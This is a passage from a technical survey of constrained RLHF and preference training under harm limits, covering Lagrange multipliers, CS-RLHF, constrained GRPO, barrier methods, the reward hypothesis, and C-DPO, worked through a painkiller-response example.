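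The Safe RLHF experiments also included models trained on r − νc with seven fixed values of ν, from 0.01 to 100, to test whether adjusting the multiplier helped. Values of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Values of 1 and 2 did better, but scored below Safe RLHF when GPT-4 compared each model with Alpaca-7B. If the KL-penalized problem were solved exactly, fixing the weight at the multiplier's final value would give the same policy, so the main advantage of adjusting the multiplier is that it finds this weight in one run. The experiment doesn't show whether a value between those tested would have matched Safe RLHF, or whether changing the weight during training helps in itself.

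### When only the average policy is good

Training can end with a bad model even if it finds the best policy for each value of λ. In the painkiller example without the KL penalty, the best policy jumps from A to C as λ rises past 10. A's harm is above the limit and C's is below it, so λ keeps crossing 10. Over many passes, the average of the policies approaches the even mix of A and C, but the final model always gives A or always gives C.

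A developer could recover the average by saving many versions of the model and picking one at random for each request, but some of the versions in use would then break the limit. Averaging the models' parameters would not achieve the same result, because the resulting model does not generally give the average of their probabilities.

A KL penalty smooths the jump, and the updates in the table above settle with a step size of 2. With a step size of 10, λ ends up alternating between about 9.06 and 10.94, and mean harm between 0.69 and 0.31. Partial policy updates can make the oscillation worse. Li and colleagues explain why with a game in which one player chooses x to maximize xy and the other chooses y to minimize it. The solution is x = y = 0. If both players take ordinary gradient steps of size α, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by √(1 + α²), so they spiral outwards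 however small α is.

Their remedy, optimistic primal-dual training, updates the policy (the "primal" variable) and the multiplier (the "dual" variable) using a prediction of each other's next value. Each pass makes a provisional update of both, then uses the provisional values to compute the real update. A simpler version replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_(t−1), which assumes that the gradient will change as much on the next step as it did on the last. If both players in the xy game use this version with α = 0.1, their distance from the solution eventually shrinks by about 0.5% per step, whereas ordinary steps increase it by about 0.5%.

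Li and colleagues prove that the policy and the multiplier both converge to the solution when the method can compute each policy update exactly. The bound on their distance from the solution shrinks by a constant factor on each pass. The result covers the last policy, which is the one a developer would deploy. It assumes Slater's condition, bounded rewards, and a reference model that gives every response some probability. For a neural network, where updates are only approximate, they prove convergence to a region around the solution whose size depends on the error in each update.

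In a small simulation, the policy chose between two responses, one of which earned a reward of 1 but was allowed at most 30% of the time. The reference model already gave that response 30% of the time, so the best policy was to match the reference model. Training kept oscillating with ordinary updates but converged with optimistic ones.

The language model test used Alpaca-7B with the reward and cost models that Dai and colleagues had released. Li and colleagues applied the 2g_t − g_(t−1) correction to the multiplier and left the policy's PPO update unchanged. Their method met the safety limit and ended with higher reward and better safety than ordinary training. But they had chosen large step sizes to make ordinary training unstable. The multiplier's step size was 0.5, against 0.01 to 0.04 in Safe RLHF, and the policy's learning rate was about five times as high. The scores came from learned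 reward and safety models, with no human judges. The experiment supports using the method to stop oscillation, but it does not show that oscillation was harming Safe RLHF at its original settings.

### A fixed penalty above the limit

Another way to stop the multiplier from oscillating is not to adjust it. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, propose a method called CS-RLHF, which maximises

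J_R(π) − λ · max(0, J_C(π) − b)

with a fixed λ. The penalty applies only while the average cost is above the limit, so the model gains nothing by pushing it lower.

With this small change, a fixed λ can single out the even mix of A and C in the painkiller example, which no fixed weight could do. With a harm limit of 0.5 and no KL penalty, the best mean helpfulness at mean harm m is 10m. If λ is 20, the objective is 10m up to the limit and 10 − 10m above it, so the even mix is the best policy. The same holds for any λ above 10. In an ordinary weighted sum with a harm weight of 20, the best policy would always give C. If λ is only 5, the objective keeps rising above the limit, and the best policy always gives A. The penalty has to exceed λ*, the multiplier that the adjustable method would have found.

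Pandit and colleagues prove a guarantee that does not require knowing λ*. If λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max is the largest possible reward, the best policy under their objective has an average cost of at most b + ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. They prove the cost bound by contradiction. If the average cost were more than b + ε, the penalty would exceed R_max and the objective would be negative. But the best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so its objective equals its reward, which is at least zero.

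That last step requires rewards that are never negative. The theorem allows rewards between −R_max and R_max, and in that case the argument requires λ to be at least 2R_max/ε. Learned reward models give negative scores, so the correction matters for anyone calculating a penalty from the theorem. Pandit and colleagues instead chose λ by trial in their experiments. They also point out that their guarantee covers the average cost, not the cost of each response, and it applies to the exact best policy, which training may not reach.

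CS-RLHF also replaces the cost model. Pandit and colleagues trained a classifier on 2,500 responses labeled safe or unsafe, without comparisons, because they believe comparisons distort the zero point that separates safe costs from unsafe ones. In their example, judges repeatedly rank one safe response as more harmful than another safe response, whose cost is −0.9. If there are twice as many comparisons as labels, the first response ends up with a cost of about +0.1, which is unsafe. But in the loss that Dai and colleagues published, every comparison comes with a label for each of the two responses, so the first response gets one label per comparison. The same calculation then gives it a cost of −0.45, which is still safe.

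Their measurements are more troubling for Safe RLHF. On 1,000 examples from its own test data, its cost model flagged 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe, for an accuracy of 58%. Dai and colleagues had reported about 86% for a cost model trained on data from all three rounds, and the two figures are hard to reconcile. A CS-RLHF cost model trained on the same data flagged 22 of the safe responses and missed 8 of the 534 unsafe ones.

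To separate the effects of the two changes, Pandit and colleagues trained a model with each combination and asked people to judge the models' responses to prompts from their own test set.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe | Safe and helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed, only above the limit | 70.3% | 63.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Adjustable multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% |
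| CS-RLHF | Fixed, only above the limit | 93.6% | 90.3% |

The new penalty alone added about 6 points of safety and the new cost model about 11, but together they added almost 30. This suggests that most of the penalty's benefit depends on an accurate cost model. The test set favours CS-RLHF because it included jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick the model into unsafe answers, of the kind the new cost model had trained on. In a larger comparison on 1,172 prompts, human judges preferred CS-RLHF to Safe RLHF 59% of the time on harmlessness and 54% on helpfulness, with ties counted as half.

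λ still needs some tuning. With λ between 3 and 10, many responses to jailbreaks remained unsafe. With λ at 30, every response scored as safe, but many useful responses were lost. If the problem is solved exactly, raising λ above λ* changes nothing, and the average cost stays at the limit if the limit affects the solution. A model that ends up well below the limit has therefore overshot, and at least some of the lost helpfulness probably comes from the training steps. The fixed penalty behaves like a multiplier with only two settings, because the weight on cost jumps from zero to λ when the average cost crosses the limit.

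### Multipliers and group scores

PPO trains a second network to predict how well a response will do, and it rewards responses that beat the prediction. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) needs no second network. It samples several responses to the same prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides the result by the scores' standard deviation. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, found that this division interferes with multipliers.

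The obvious way to combine the two is to compute S = r − λc for each response and then standardise S. Writing r̄ and c̄ for the group averages and σ_S for the standard deviation of S, the result is

[(r − r̄) − λ · (c − c̄)] / σ_S.

However, σ_S depends on λ. Take a group with one each of the painkiller responses A, B and C. At λ = 0, σ_S is 4.11, and at λ = 10 it is 0.47, because the helpfulness of each response nearly cancels its penalty. Raising the multiplier from 0 to 10 therefore makes the reward term almost nine times stronger, although the change was meant only to penalise harm. Girgis and colleagues show that with several constraints, changing one multiplier also changes the influence of the reward and of every other constraint. Scores that vary widely within a group also dominate those that vary little.

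Their repair is to standardise the reward and the cost separately and then combine them:

(r − r̄)/σ_r − λ · (c − c̄)/σ_c.

Now the divisors do not depend on λ. But taking out the factor 1/σ_r gives

(1/σ_r) · [(r − r̄) − λ · (σ_r/σ_c) · (c − c̄)],

so the actual price of a unit of cost is λσ_r/σ_c instead of λ. In the group above, σ_r is 4.11 and σ_c is 0.41, so a multiplier of 1 does the work of about 10 in the original problem. If the ratio were the same for every prompt, this would not matter, since the updates would simply settle on a smaller λ. In practice the ratio varies, and the same harm costs more on prompts where the rewards are widely spread than on those where they are close together. Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that the repair does not preserve the original Lagrangian exactly. They defend it on the grounds that training becomes more stable.

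The cost is 1 for a response that breaks a rule and 0 otherwise, so a limit is a maximum rate of violations. Low limits leave few violations to learn from. At a violation rate of 1%, about 92% of groups of eight responses contain none.

The first test of the repair used a simulated grid, where an agent had to reach a goal and could step on lava or run low on battery at most 1% of the time. When the program combined the scores first, violations fell almost to zero early and stayed there, even though the multipliers were small. With the repair, violations rose to the limit as the multipliers adjusted, and results varied less between runs.

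The repair also helped a vision-language model that plans routes for a self-driving car. The limits required the model to avoid causing collisions, stay on the drivable area and keep to the correct direction in 99% of cases. On a driving score from 0 to 1, the model began at 0.65 on real scenes and 0.44 on synthetic ones that test recovery from mistakes. Combining first raised the real-scene score to 0.74 but left the synthetic score at 0.44. Standardising first, as the repair does, raised them to 0.77 and 0.52. PPO with an ordinary multiplier did worse than the repaired method on the real scenes, at 0.74, but slightly better on the synthetic ones, at 0.54.

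In their experiments with language models, Girgis and colleagues used grade-school mathematics problems. The reward favoured short answers, while the constraints required answers to be correct, to follow the right format and to be whole numbers. The table shows the share of correct answers for three sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

| Parameters | GRPO, combined first | GRPO, standardised first | PPO with a multiplier |
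|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 64.0% | 71.2% | 60.4% |
| 3 billion | 75.1% | 80.2% | 64.2% |
| 7 billion | 73.1% | 88.7% | 89.1% |

The problem without the repair was clearest in the largest model. When the program combined the scores first, answers averaged 120 tokens, compared with 257 after the repair, and about one more answer in every six was wrong, because the reward for brevity outweighed the limit on errors. PPO did as well as the repaired method at this size, but it required training an extra network.

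### Convergence and safety during training

Other work from 2026 examines what constrained training can guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that a method with multipliers reaches the best policy within the limits when it learns directly from human judgements, without fitting reward or cost models. The number of updates and judgements it needs grows polynomially with the accuracy required. Their policies have a separate parameter for every combination of state and action, which is impossible for a language model. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, treat constrained training as a special case of preparing for the worst of many possible objectives. They prove that alternating updates to the policy and to an opponent that chooses the objective approach a point where neither can improve by a small step. Their proof requires the objective to curve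 downwards in the opponent's variable, but the Lagrangian is linear in λ, so applying the proof to it would require an extra term, such as a small penalty on λ².

A method that converges to a safe policy can still pass through unsafe ones on the way, because the multiplier rises only after the model has broken the limit. This matters if people see the responses during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a barrier term, η · log(margin), which is added to the objective. The margin is the distance left before the policy breaks the limit, and η is a small constant. The barrier pushes the policy away from the limit with a weight of η/margin. With η = 0.1, the weight is 0.2 when the margin is 0.5 and 10 when the margin is 0.01.

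Chen and colleagues prove that if training starts from a safe policy and takes cautious enough steps, then with high probability every policy it tries stays within the limits. This caution requires many human judgements. Their bound on the number includes a term that grows with the fifth power of the number of policy parameters, so it is too large to be a practical guide for a model with billions of parameters. In their experiments, which included a language model task, the barrier method stayed within the limits throughout, while the method with multipliers crossed them repeatedly but came closer to the best achievable reward.

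## Which threshold objectives can be written as a single reward

Once the multiplier on a harm limit settles at a value λ, the policy trains on r − λc, which is an ordinary reward. For some thresholds, a developer who knew λ in advance could use this reward from the start and leave out the limit. For others, no single reward works, or the reward has the right optimum but ranks the remaining policies wrongly.

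### Two ways to express a task

In reinforcement learning, the reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward that an agent receives over time. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* with a thought experiment. A designer, Alice, has a task in mind and can convey it to an agent, Bob, only by choosing a Markov reward for him to maximise.

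Whether a reward can convey a task depends on what counts as conveying it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, distinguish a weaker sense from a stronger one. In the weaker sense, the task is a policy, and a reward conveys it by making that policy optimal. In the stronger sense, the task is a ranking of all policies, and a reward must reproduce the whole ranking.

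The weaker meaning is easy to satisfy for any stationary deterministic policy, meaning one that always takes the same action in a given state. The reward can be 0 for the action this policy would take and −1 for every other action. The policy then loses nothing, while any other policy loses a point each time it acts differently. But to write this reward, Alice must already know the right action in every state, which Bob's training was supposed to find out.

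Some tasks fail even the weaker test. Skalse and Abate show that the optimal policies for a reward are exactly those that choose only from a set of best actions in each state. So no reward can make playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy, because always playing rock would be just as good. Abel and colleagues give an example with two states and two actions, where a policy is acceptable if it takes different actions in the two states. Any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes the two unacceptable ones optimal. The same problem could arise if a language model's developer accepted British or American spelling but wanted the same one in every reply. A reward that scores replies one at a time cannot give both consistent policies a higher score than one that switches from prompt to prompt.

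Abel and colleagues prove that some tasks have no suitable reward, whether the task is a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies or a ranking of trajectories (sequences of states and actions). They also give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward if one exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward.

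Skalse and Abate prefer the stronger meaning because training seldom finds the best policy, so the reward has to compare the imperfect policies that training does find. The painkiller example shows how much the two meanings can differ. If the reward is 1 for response B and 0 for A and C, the best policy is to always give B, which is what the developer wanted under a per-response limit. But on these three responses, that reward equals 10c − h, which is 5 − 4 = 1 for B and 0 for the other two, so it ranks policies as if harm were good and helpfulness bad.

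### Only weighted sums preserve the ranking

Suppose an agent has several rewards, R₁ to R_k, and let J₁ to J_k be the expected totals that a policy earns on each. An objective here is any rule that ranks policies by these totals alone. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces the ranking, then so does some weighted sum w₁R₁ + … + w_kR_k, where the weights can be negative. So if no weighted sum reproduces an objective's ranking, no single Markov reward can.

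A policy's expected total of any reward depends on how often it takes each action in each state, with later visits counted for less if future rewards are discounted. The total is the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for that action in that state, so it is a linear function of the frequencies. Suppose a reward R ranks policies the same way as the objective, and let J be its expected total. Two policies with the same J₁ to J_k tie under the objective, so they must also have the same J. Any shift in the frequencies that leaves J₁ to J_k unchanged therefore leaves J unchanged.

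This holds for every direction in which the frequencies can shift, because the lists for all the policies together fill a solid region. By a standard fact of linear algebra, a linear function that stays constant whenever k other linear functions do is a weighted sum of those k, plus perhaps a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

The economist John Harsanyi proved a similar theorem about social choice in 1955. In his theorem, each member of a group has a utility for every outcome, and so does the group. If the group is indifferent between two lotteries over outcomes whenever each member expects the same utility from both, then the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities. Skalse and Abate's version replaces the members' utilities with separate rewards, and outcomes with trajectories. Harsanyi assumed a finite number of outcomes and considered every lottery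 over them. An agent may face infinitely many trajectories and can produce only some lotteries over them, so the theorem about rewards needed its own proof.

Skalse and Abate apply the theorem to four objectives and find that a single reward can express each of them only in special cases.

| Objective | How it ranks policies | When a single reward can express it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict priority order | By the first total, then by the second if the first is tied, and so on | All the rewards that distinguish between policies rank them identically or in exactly reverse order |
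| Max-min | By the lowest of the totals | The same total is lowest for every policy |
| Counted thresholds | By the number of totals that reach their thresholds | Every threshold is within reach of all policies or of none |
| Constrained maximisation | By the limited total until it reaches its threshold, then by the other total | The two rewards rank policies identically, or all policies meet the limit, or none do |

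A priority order over two goals cannot be written as a single reward. The second goal needs some weight to break ties on the first, but with any weight above zero, a large gain on the second goal outweighs a small enough loss on the first, which the priority order forbids. An objective that counts how many thresholds are met cannot be written as a single reward either, because the count jumps by whole numbers, while the total of any reward changes smoothly as one policy blends into another.

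Constrained maximisation cannot be written as a single reward in the painkiller example. With an average harm limit of 0.5, an even mix of A and C should rank first, always choosing C second, and always choosing A last. Under any reward, the even mix scores exactly halfway between always choosing A and always choosing C, so it cannot score higher than both.

### The monitoring problem

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same failure in a task that unfolds over time. An agent moves between three places, R₀, R₁ and R₂. From R₀ it must go to R₁ or R₂. At R₁ or R₂ it can stay or return to R₀. It has to spend at least a third of its time at each of R₁ and R₂, and otherwise as much time as possible at R₀.

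The two requirements take up two thirds of the agent's time, so it can spend at most one third at R₀. It reaches this maximum by tossing a fair coin at every step, because it then spends a third of its time in each place.

To turn the task into a single reward, put a multiplier on each requirement. The reward at each step is

1[at R₀] + λ₁ · (1[at R₁] − 1/3) + λ₂ · (1[at R₂] − 1/3),

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R₀ at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little for R₁ and R₂ together. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays at R₁ forever, and if λ₂ is the larger it stays at R₂.

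At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the reward is 1 − 2/3 = 1/3 in every place, so every policy earns the same, including the coin-tossing policy and one that never leaves R₁. These multipliers are right in the sense that the constrained optimum is among the best policies, but the reward doesn't distinguish it from any other policy.

Their remedy is to make the multipliers part of the state. During training, the program draws many different values of λ₁ and λ₂, gives them to the policy as input along with the agent's position, and computes the reward above with those values. This is ordinary reinforcement learning, and it produces one policy that can choose actions for any multiplier values. When the agent is in use, the multipliers start at zero, and the program keeps updating them by the usual rule, raising each one when the agent has recently fallen short of its requirement.

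Each multiplier therefore tracks how far the agent has fallen short of the time required in a place. In the monitoring problem, the multipliers climb towards 1 and then hover around it, and the agent keeps switching between returning to R₀ and staying put. No single setting of the multipliers gives an acceptable policy, but in the simulation the agent spent an average of one third of its time at R₁. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run averages meet every requirement with probability one, and that the loss on the main objective is at most proportional to the multipliers' step size. The proof assumes that some policy meets every requirement by some margin. In a larger test with four regions to monitor, all 100 runs met all four requirements.

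Adding to the state does not contradict Skalse and Abate's theorem, which compares objectives and rewards on the same set of states. For a chatbot, the extra state would be a running tally of recent harm across all its users. After a week with little harm, the model would become more permissive, but only up to a point, because the multiplier cannot fall below zero. Two people could get different answers to the same question because of what other users had asked earlier, which a developer might find hard to justify.

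### Which assumptions about preferences a limit breaks

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, ask which preferences a reward can represent. They consider preferences between lotteries over histories, where a history is everything the agent has observed and done. The first four of their five conditions are the classic axioms of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern:

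- Completeness: for any two lotteries, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if X is at least as good as Y, and Y at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- Independence: the preference between X and Y stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with a third lottery.
- Continuity: if X is better than Y, and Y better than Z, then some mix of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.

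Preferences satisfy these four axioms exactly when each history can be assigned a utility u such that expected utility ranks the lotteries. The fifth axiom requires that adding the same step t to the front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when a Markov reward r and a discount γ exist such that u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

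An objective that satisfies the first four axioms but not the fifth can still be written as a reward, but that reward may depend on the entire history. The reward for each step is the resulting change in utility. In text generation, the state already contains the entire history, so this reward is Markov. An objective for a language model therefore only needs to satisfy the first four axioms, of which independence and continuity are particularly important.

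Bowling and colleagues show with a two-step environment that constrained problems can break both. The painkiller example with an average harm limit of 0.5 also breaks both. Always C is better than always A, because A breaks the limit. Mixing each policy half and half with always C leaves always C unchanged, with a helpfulness of 0, but turns always A into an even mix of A and C, which meets the limit with a helpfulness of 5. The preference has reversed, so independence fails.

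The threshold objective violates continuity, which requires some blend of the best and worst options to be exactly as good as the middle one. Here the even mix is best, always C is in the middle and always A is worst. The even mix alone is better than always C, but blending in any amount of always A pushes harm above 0.5 and makes the result worse than always C.

A strict priority order violates continuity but satisfies independence. Bowling and colleagues note that Melvin Hausner extended utility to several dimensions in 1953 by dropping continuity.

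Someone who trusts the independence axiom can take its failure as an argument against average limits. Refusing one user does nothing for another who receives response A, so it is strange that the refusal should make A acceptable. An average limit makes more sense when preventing harm depends on a limited shared resource. If a hospital has staff to double-check a fixed number of risky answers a day, whether one more is acceptable depends on how many others there are.

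### Rewards that change during training

Before Bowling and colleagues' paper, Szepesvári argued in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) that constrained problems count against the hypothesis. The example has two states, left and right, and two rewards, a main reward and a second reward that must average at least zero. Only the first step matters. In the left state, the agent can stay, which earns 0 on both rewards, or move right, which earns +1 on the main reward and −1 on the second. In the right state, it can only stay, which earns +1 on both.

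Suppose the agent starts on the left 80% of the time. The 20% of starts on the right contribute 0.2 to the second reward, which lets the agent move right in at most a quarter of its starts on the left. If it starts on the left only 60% of the time, it can move right in up to two thirds of them. The best policy therefore chooses at random whether to move right from the left, with a probability that depends on how often each starting state occurs.

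The correct multiplier is 1, at which moving and staying in the left state both earn zero. Szepesvári calls it a fallacy to think that finding this multiplier solves the problem. A problem with a single reward always has a deterministic best policy, but here both deterministic policies are wrong. Always moving breaks the requirement, and always staying earns less than the requirement allows. The correct policy ties with infinitely many others, so maximizing the single reward does not identify it.

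Szepesvári compares this to rock, paper, scissors. Against an opponent who plays all three equally often, every strategy wins equally often. But a player who always chose rock would soon lose, because the opponent would adjust. Similarly, the constrained optimum is the policy that still does well when the multiplier can readjust.

Szepesvári therefore suggested readjusting the multiplier throughout training, faster than the policy changes. In a small simulation with two actions, the policy settled at the right probability when the multiplier changed faster than the policy, but swung between its extremes when the multiplier changed more slowly. Most papers at the time that updated the two at different speeds made the multiplier the slower one. Szepesvári had not seen a complete proof that making it the faster one works.

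*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) develops the idea of a changing reward into a general method. The method minimises a convex function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. A function is convex if its value at any weighted average of two points is at most the same weighted average of its values at those points. Distance from a target is one example, and constrained maximisation also fits the framework.

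They first confirm that for some convex objectives, no fixed reward has the same set of best policies, again because a fixed reward always has a deterministic best policy. They then recast the problem as a two-player game. In each round, one player sets a reward and the other finds a good policy for it. If both players learn well enough, the average of the policies from K rounds approaches the best one, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√K.

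One simple rule for the first player is to reward whatever would reduce f fastest at the average so far. Suppose the aim in the painkiller example is a mean helpfulness of 4, and f is the squared distance from that target. If H is the average helpfulness of the policies so far, response y gets a reward of 2 · (4 − H) · h(y). More helpful responses get a higher reward when H is below 4 and a lower reward when H is above 4.

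| Round | Average before the round | Best policy for the current reward | Average after the round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | always C (starting choice) | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | always A | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | always C | 3.33 |
| 4 | 3.33 | always A | 5 |
| 5 | 5 | always C | 4 |

After five rounds, the average of the five policies gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time, which meets the target exactly, although none of the five comes close on its own.

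Zahavy and colleagues show that an agent that can only maximise rewards can still learn a convex objective if a separate process keeps updating the rewards. The agent still learns from rewards, but the goal is defined by the rule that sets them, and no single reward can express it. The guarantee also covers only the average policy, which is as awkward to deploy here as it is with oscillating multipliers. For non-convex objectives such as counted thresholds, the method gives only upper and lower bounds on the best achievable value.

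### Thresholds inside and outside the average

The results so far are about reinforcement learning in general, and their application to language models here is a deduction. In most cases, whether an objective can be written as a single reward depends on whether the threshold is applied before or after averaging.

With a helpfulness threshold of 4, thresholding the average gives a policy the score min(E[h], 4), while averaging thresholded scores gives it E[min(h, 4)]. A policy that always gives B scores 4 on both. A policy that gives A 40% of the time and C 60% of the time also scores 4 on the first, but only 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 on the second, because A's helpfulness above 4 no longer makes up for C's shortfall.

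The second objective is the expected value of a score computed for each response, so it is an ordinary reward. It cannot exceed 4, and it equals 4 only if every response reaches the threshold. If it is 3.9, the average shortfall is 0.1, so at most 10% of responses can fall short by a full point or more. The first objective is not an ordinary reward, because it ranks policies by mean helpfulness up to 4 and treats all policies with a mean of 4 or more as equal, and no weighting of helpfulness can do both.

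In many environments, even the second kind of threshold cannot be written as a single Markov reward. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discounted totals of two Markov rewards rank every conceivable trajectory in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, then one total is a rescaled and shifted version of the other. No Markov reward can therefore have a total equal to, say, the logarithm of another's total. Intuitively, this is because the reward at one step cannot depend on how much reward the agent has already received.

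Skalse and Abate mention an exception: a designer can apply any function to the total reward in environments shaped like a tree, where only one path leads to each state. They give the exception little weight because building such a reward takes detailed knowledge of the environment and the result would not carry over to another one. Text generation is shaped like a tree because the state holds all the text so far. The objection about detailed knowledge is weaker for text generation, since scoring a finished response requires only the prompt and the response.

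A limit on every response can therefore go straight into the reward:

R(x, y) = h(x, y) if c(x, y) ≤ b, and −M otherwise.

If every prompt has at least one allowed response, and −M is lower than the score of any allowed response, a single reward is enough when there is no KL penalty. The best policy then gives the most helpful allowed response to each prompt. In the painkiller example, with a harm limit of 0.5, that response is B. With a KL penalty, the best policy can still give a disallowed response. If M = 10, β = 1 and the reference model gives each painkiller response a third of the time, the best policy gives A about once in 1.2 million responses.

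This reward expresses the limit only in the weaker sense. In the strict sense, a policy that gives A once in a trillion responses and otherwise gives B breaks the limit, so it should rank below always refusing. But for any finite M, such a policy ranks above always refusing if its probability of giving A is small enough. An infinite M would correct the ranking, but every policy with any chance of giving A would then have an average reward of minus infinity, so training could not distinguish one chance in a trillion from certainty.

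Some limits combine a threshold on each response with a threshold on the average. "At most 1% of responses may be unsafe" uses one threshold to decide whether each response is unsafe and another to limit the share that are. The first can be part of a reward that is 1 for an unsafe response and 0 otherwise, but the second is still a limit on that reward's average.

### One reward for an average limit

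With a KL penalty, an objective with average limits can be written as a single reward. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues note that the constrained optimum is always among the best policies at the right multiplier. A KL penalty rules out ties, so only one policy is best there, and it must be the constrained optimum. Without the penalty, every policy in the monitoring problem tied, so maximizing the reward did not guarantee the constrained optimum.

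For a fixed λ, the proof for the standard objective applies with h − λc as the reward. The only optimal policy on the training prompts is therefore q_λ, where q_λ(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp((h − λc)/β).

It remains to find a λ at which q_λ meets the limit exactly. Differentiating the mean harm of q_λ with respect to λ gives

d E[c] / dλ = −E[Var(c)] / β,

where Var(c) is the variance of harm among q_λ's responses to one prompt. As long as some prompts have responses that differ in harm, raising λ lowers mean harm smoothly and without jumps. With bounded scores, mean harm falls from its value at λ = 0 towards the lowest average that the reference model's possible responses allow. Any limit strictly between these two values corresponds to exactly one multiplier, λ*. If the policy already meets the limit at λ = 0, then λ* is 0.

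With the KL penalty, the constrained optimum is the only optimal policy for the single reward h − λ*c. This is consistent with the earlier results because the penalty depends on the policy's own probabilities, so it is not a Markov reward, and there no longer has to be a deterministic optimal policy.

As in the painkiller example, that solution is slightly less helpful than the best policy without the penalty. A smaller β narrows this gap but makes the result more sensitive to errors in λ. The table shows mean harm at the correct λ, 10, and at two values off by 1%.

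| β | λ = 9.9 | λ = 10 | λ = 10.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| 0.01 | above 0.999 | 0.50 | below 0.001 |

At β = 0.01, the solution is still unique in theory, but a developer would have to know λ* almost exactly to benefit from it.

### What that reward still gets wrong

Even with the exact λ*, the reward does not rank suboptimal policies by whether they meet the limit. With β = 1, the policies that are best at λ = 9 and λ = 11 have mean harms of 0.70 and 0.30, so only the second meets the limit of 0.5. Yet both score about 0.10 below the optimum on h − 10c with the KL penalty. Always refusing also meets the limit but scores 0.86 below the optimum. If training stops a little early, the value of the objective therefore does not show whether the model meets the limit, and a developer must measure harm separately to find out.

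λ* also depends on the training prompts, so a policy trained with it can exceed the harm limit on new prompts. Suppose half the training prompts are the painkiller question and the other half are questions to which no answer does any harm. With β = 1 and no penalty for harm, the best policy nearly always answers the painkiller question with A. Its mean harm over all prompts is just under the limit of 0.5, so λ* is 0. If users then ask only the painkiller question, mean harm rises to almost 1, nearly twice the limit. The same is true of Szepesvári's two states, where the right behaviour in the left state depends on how often the agent starts there.

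Abel and colleagues prove a related general result, that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. They conclude that the reward's designer may need to know exactly which environment the agent will face. Skalse and Abate study tasks that concern what an agent could do, such as always remaining able to return to its starting point. They find that such a task has a reward in each environment but, except in trivial cases, no reward that works in every environment.

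Changing the limit also changes the reward. With β = 1, lowering the painkiller limit from 0.5 to 0.25 raises λ* from 10 to about 11.3, which can't be worked out from the expression h − 10c alone. A policy trained for a range of multipliers, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose, could meet the new limit without retraining, but someone would still have to measure harm on current prompts to find the right multiplier.

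## Training on preference data under limits and priorities

With a KL penalty, training under a limit on average harm is equivalent to training on a single reward, provided the developer knows the right multiplier. Safe RLHF searches for the multiplier during reinforcement learning, which takes a lot of computation and can be unstable. Several other methods instead train on pairs of responses, using direct preference optimization (DPO) or a close variant.

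### How DPO works

DPO starts from the formula for the reward in terms of its best policy, β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) plus a constant for each prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley–Terry model compares two responses to the same prompt, so a developer can fit the policy directly to the judges' choices by minimising

−log σ(β log(π(y⁺ | x) / π₀(y⁺ | x)) − β log(π(y⁻ | x) / π₀(y⁻ | x))),

averaged over all pairs, where y⁺ is the response the judge preferred and y⁻ is the other one. Training needs only the pairs and the frozen reference model, with no reinforcement-learning loop and no new responses from the policy.

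Suppose training doubles the probability of y⁺ and halves that of y⁻. With β = 1, the predicted chance that a judge prefers y⁺ rises from 50% to 80%. With β = 0.1 it rises only to 53%, so the policy has to move much further from the reference model to fit the same choices.

This loss cannot include a harm limit without modification. The preference pairs reflect a single standard, the loss has no multiplier to adjust, and comparisons provide no zero point for measuring harm.

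### Alternating DPO with multiplier updates

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zheng and Sun, 2024) deals with both problems by relabelling the pairs. Its method, C-DPO, scores both responses in each pair with a reward model and a cost model. It then draws a new winner at random, using the Bradley–Terry probabilities for reward minus λ times cost. Suppose one response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 2, and the other a reward of 1 and a cost of 0. The first wins 88% of the time at λ = 0, 50% at λ = 1 and 12% at λ = 2. DPO trains a policy on the new labels, and the developer then estimates that policy's average cost and raises or lowers λ before the next round.

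Liu and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and set a limit of 0 on the average cost. They sampled five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts and scored the responses with learned models.

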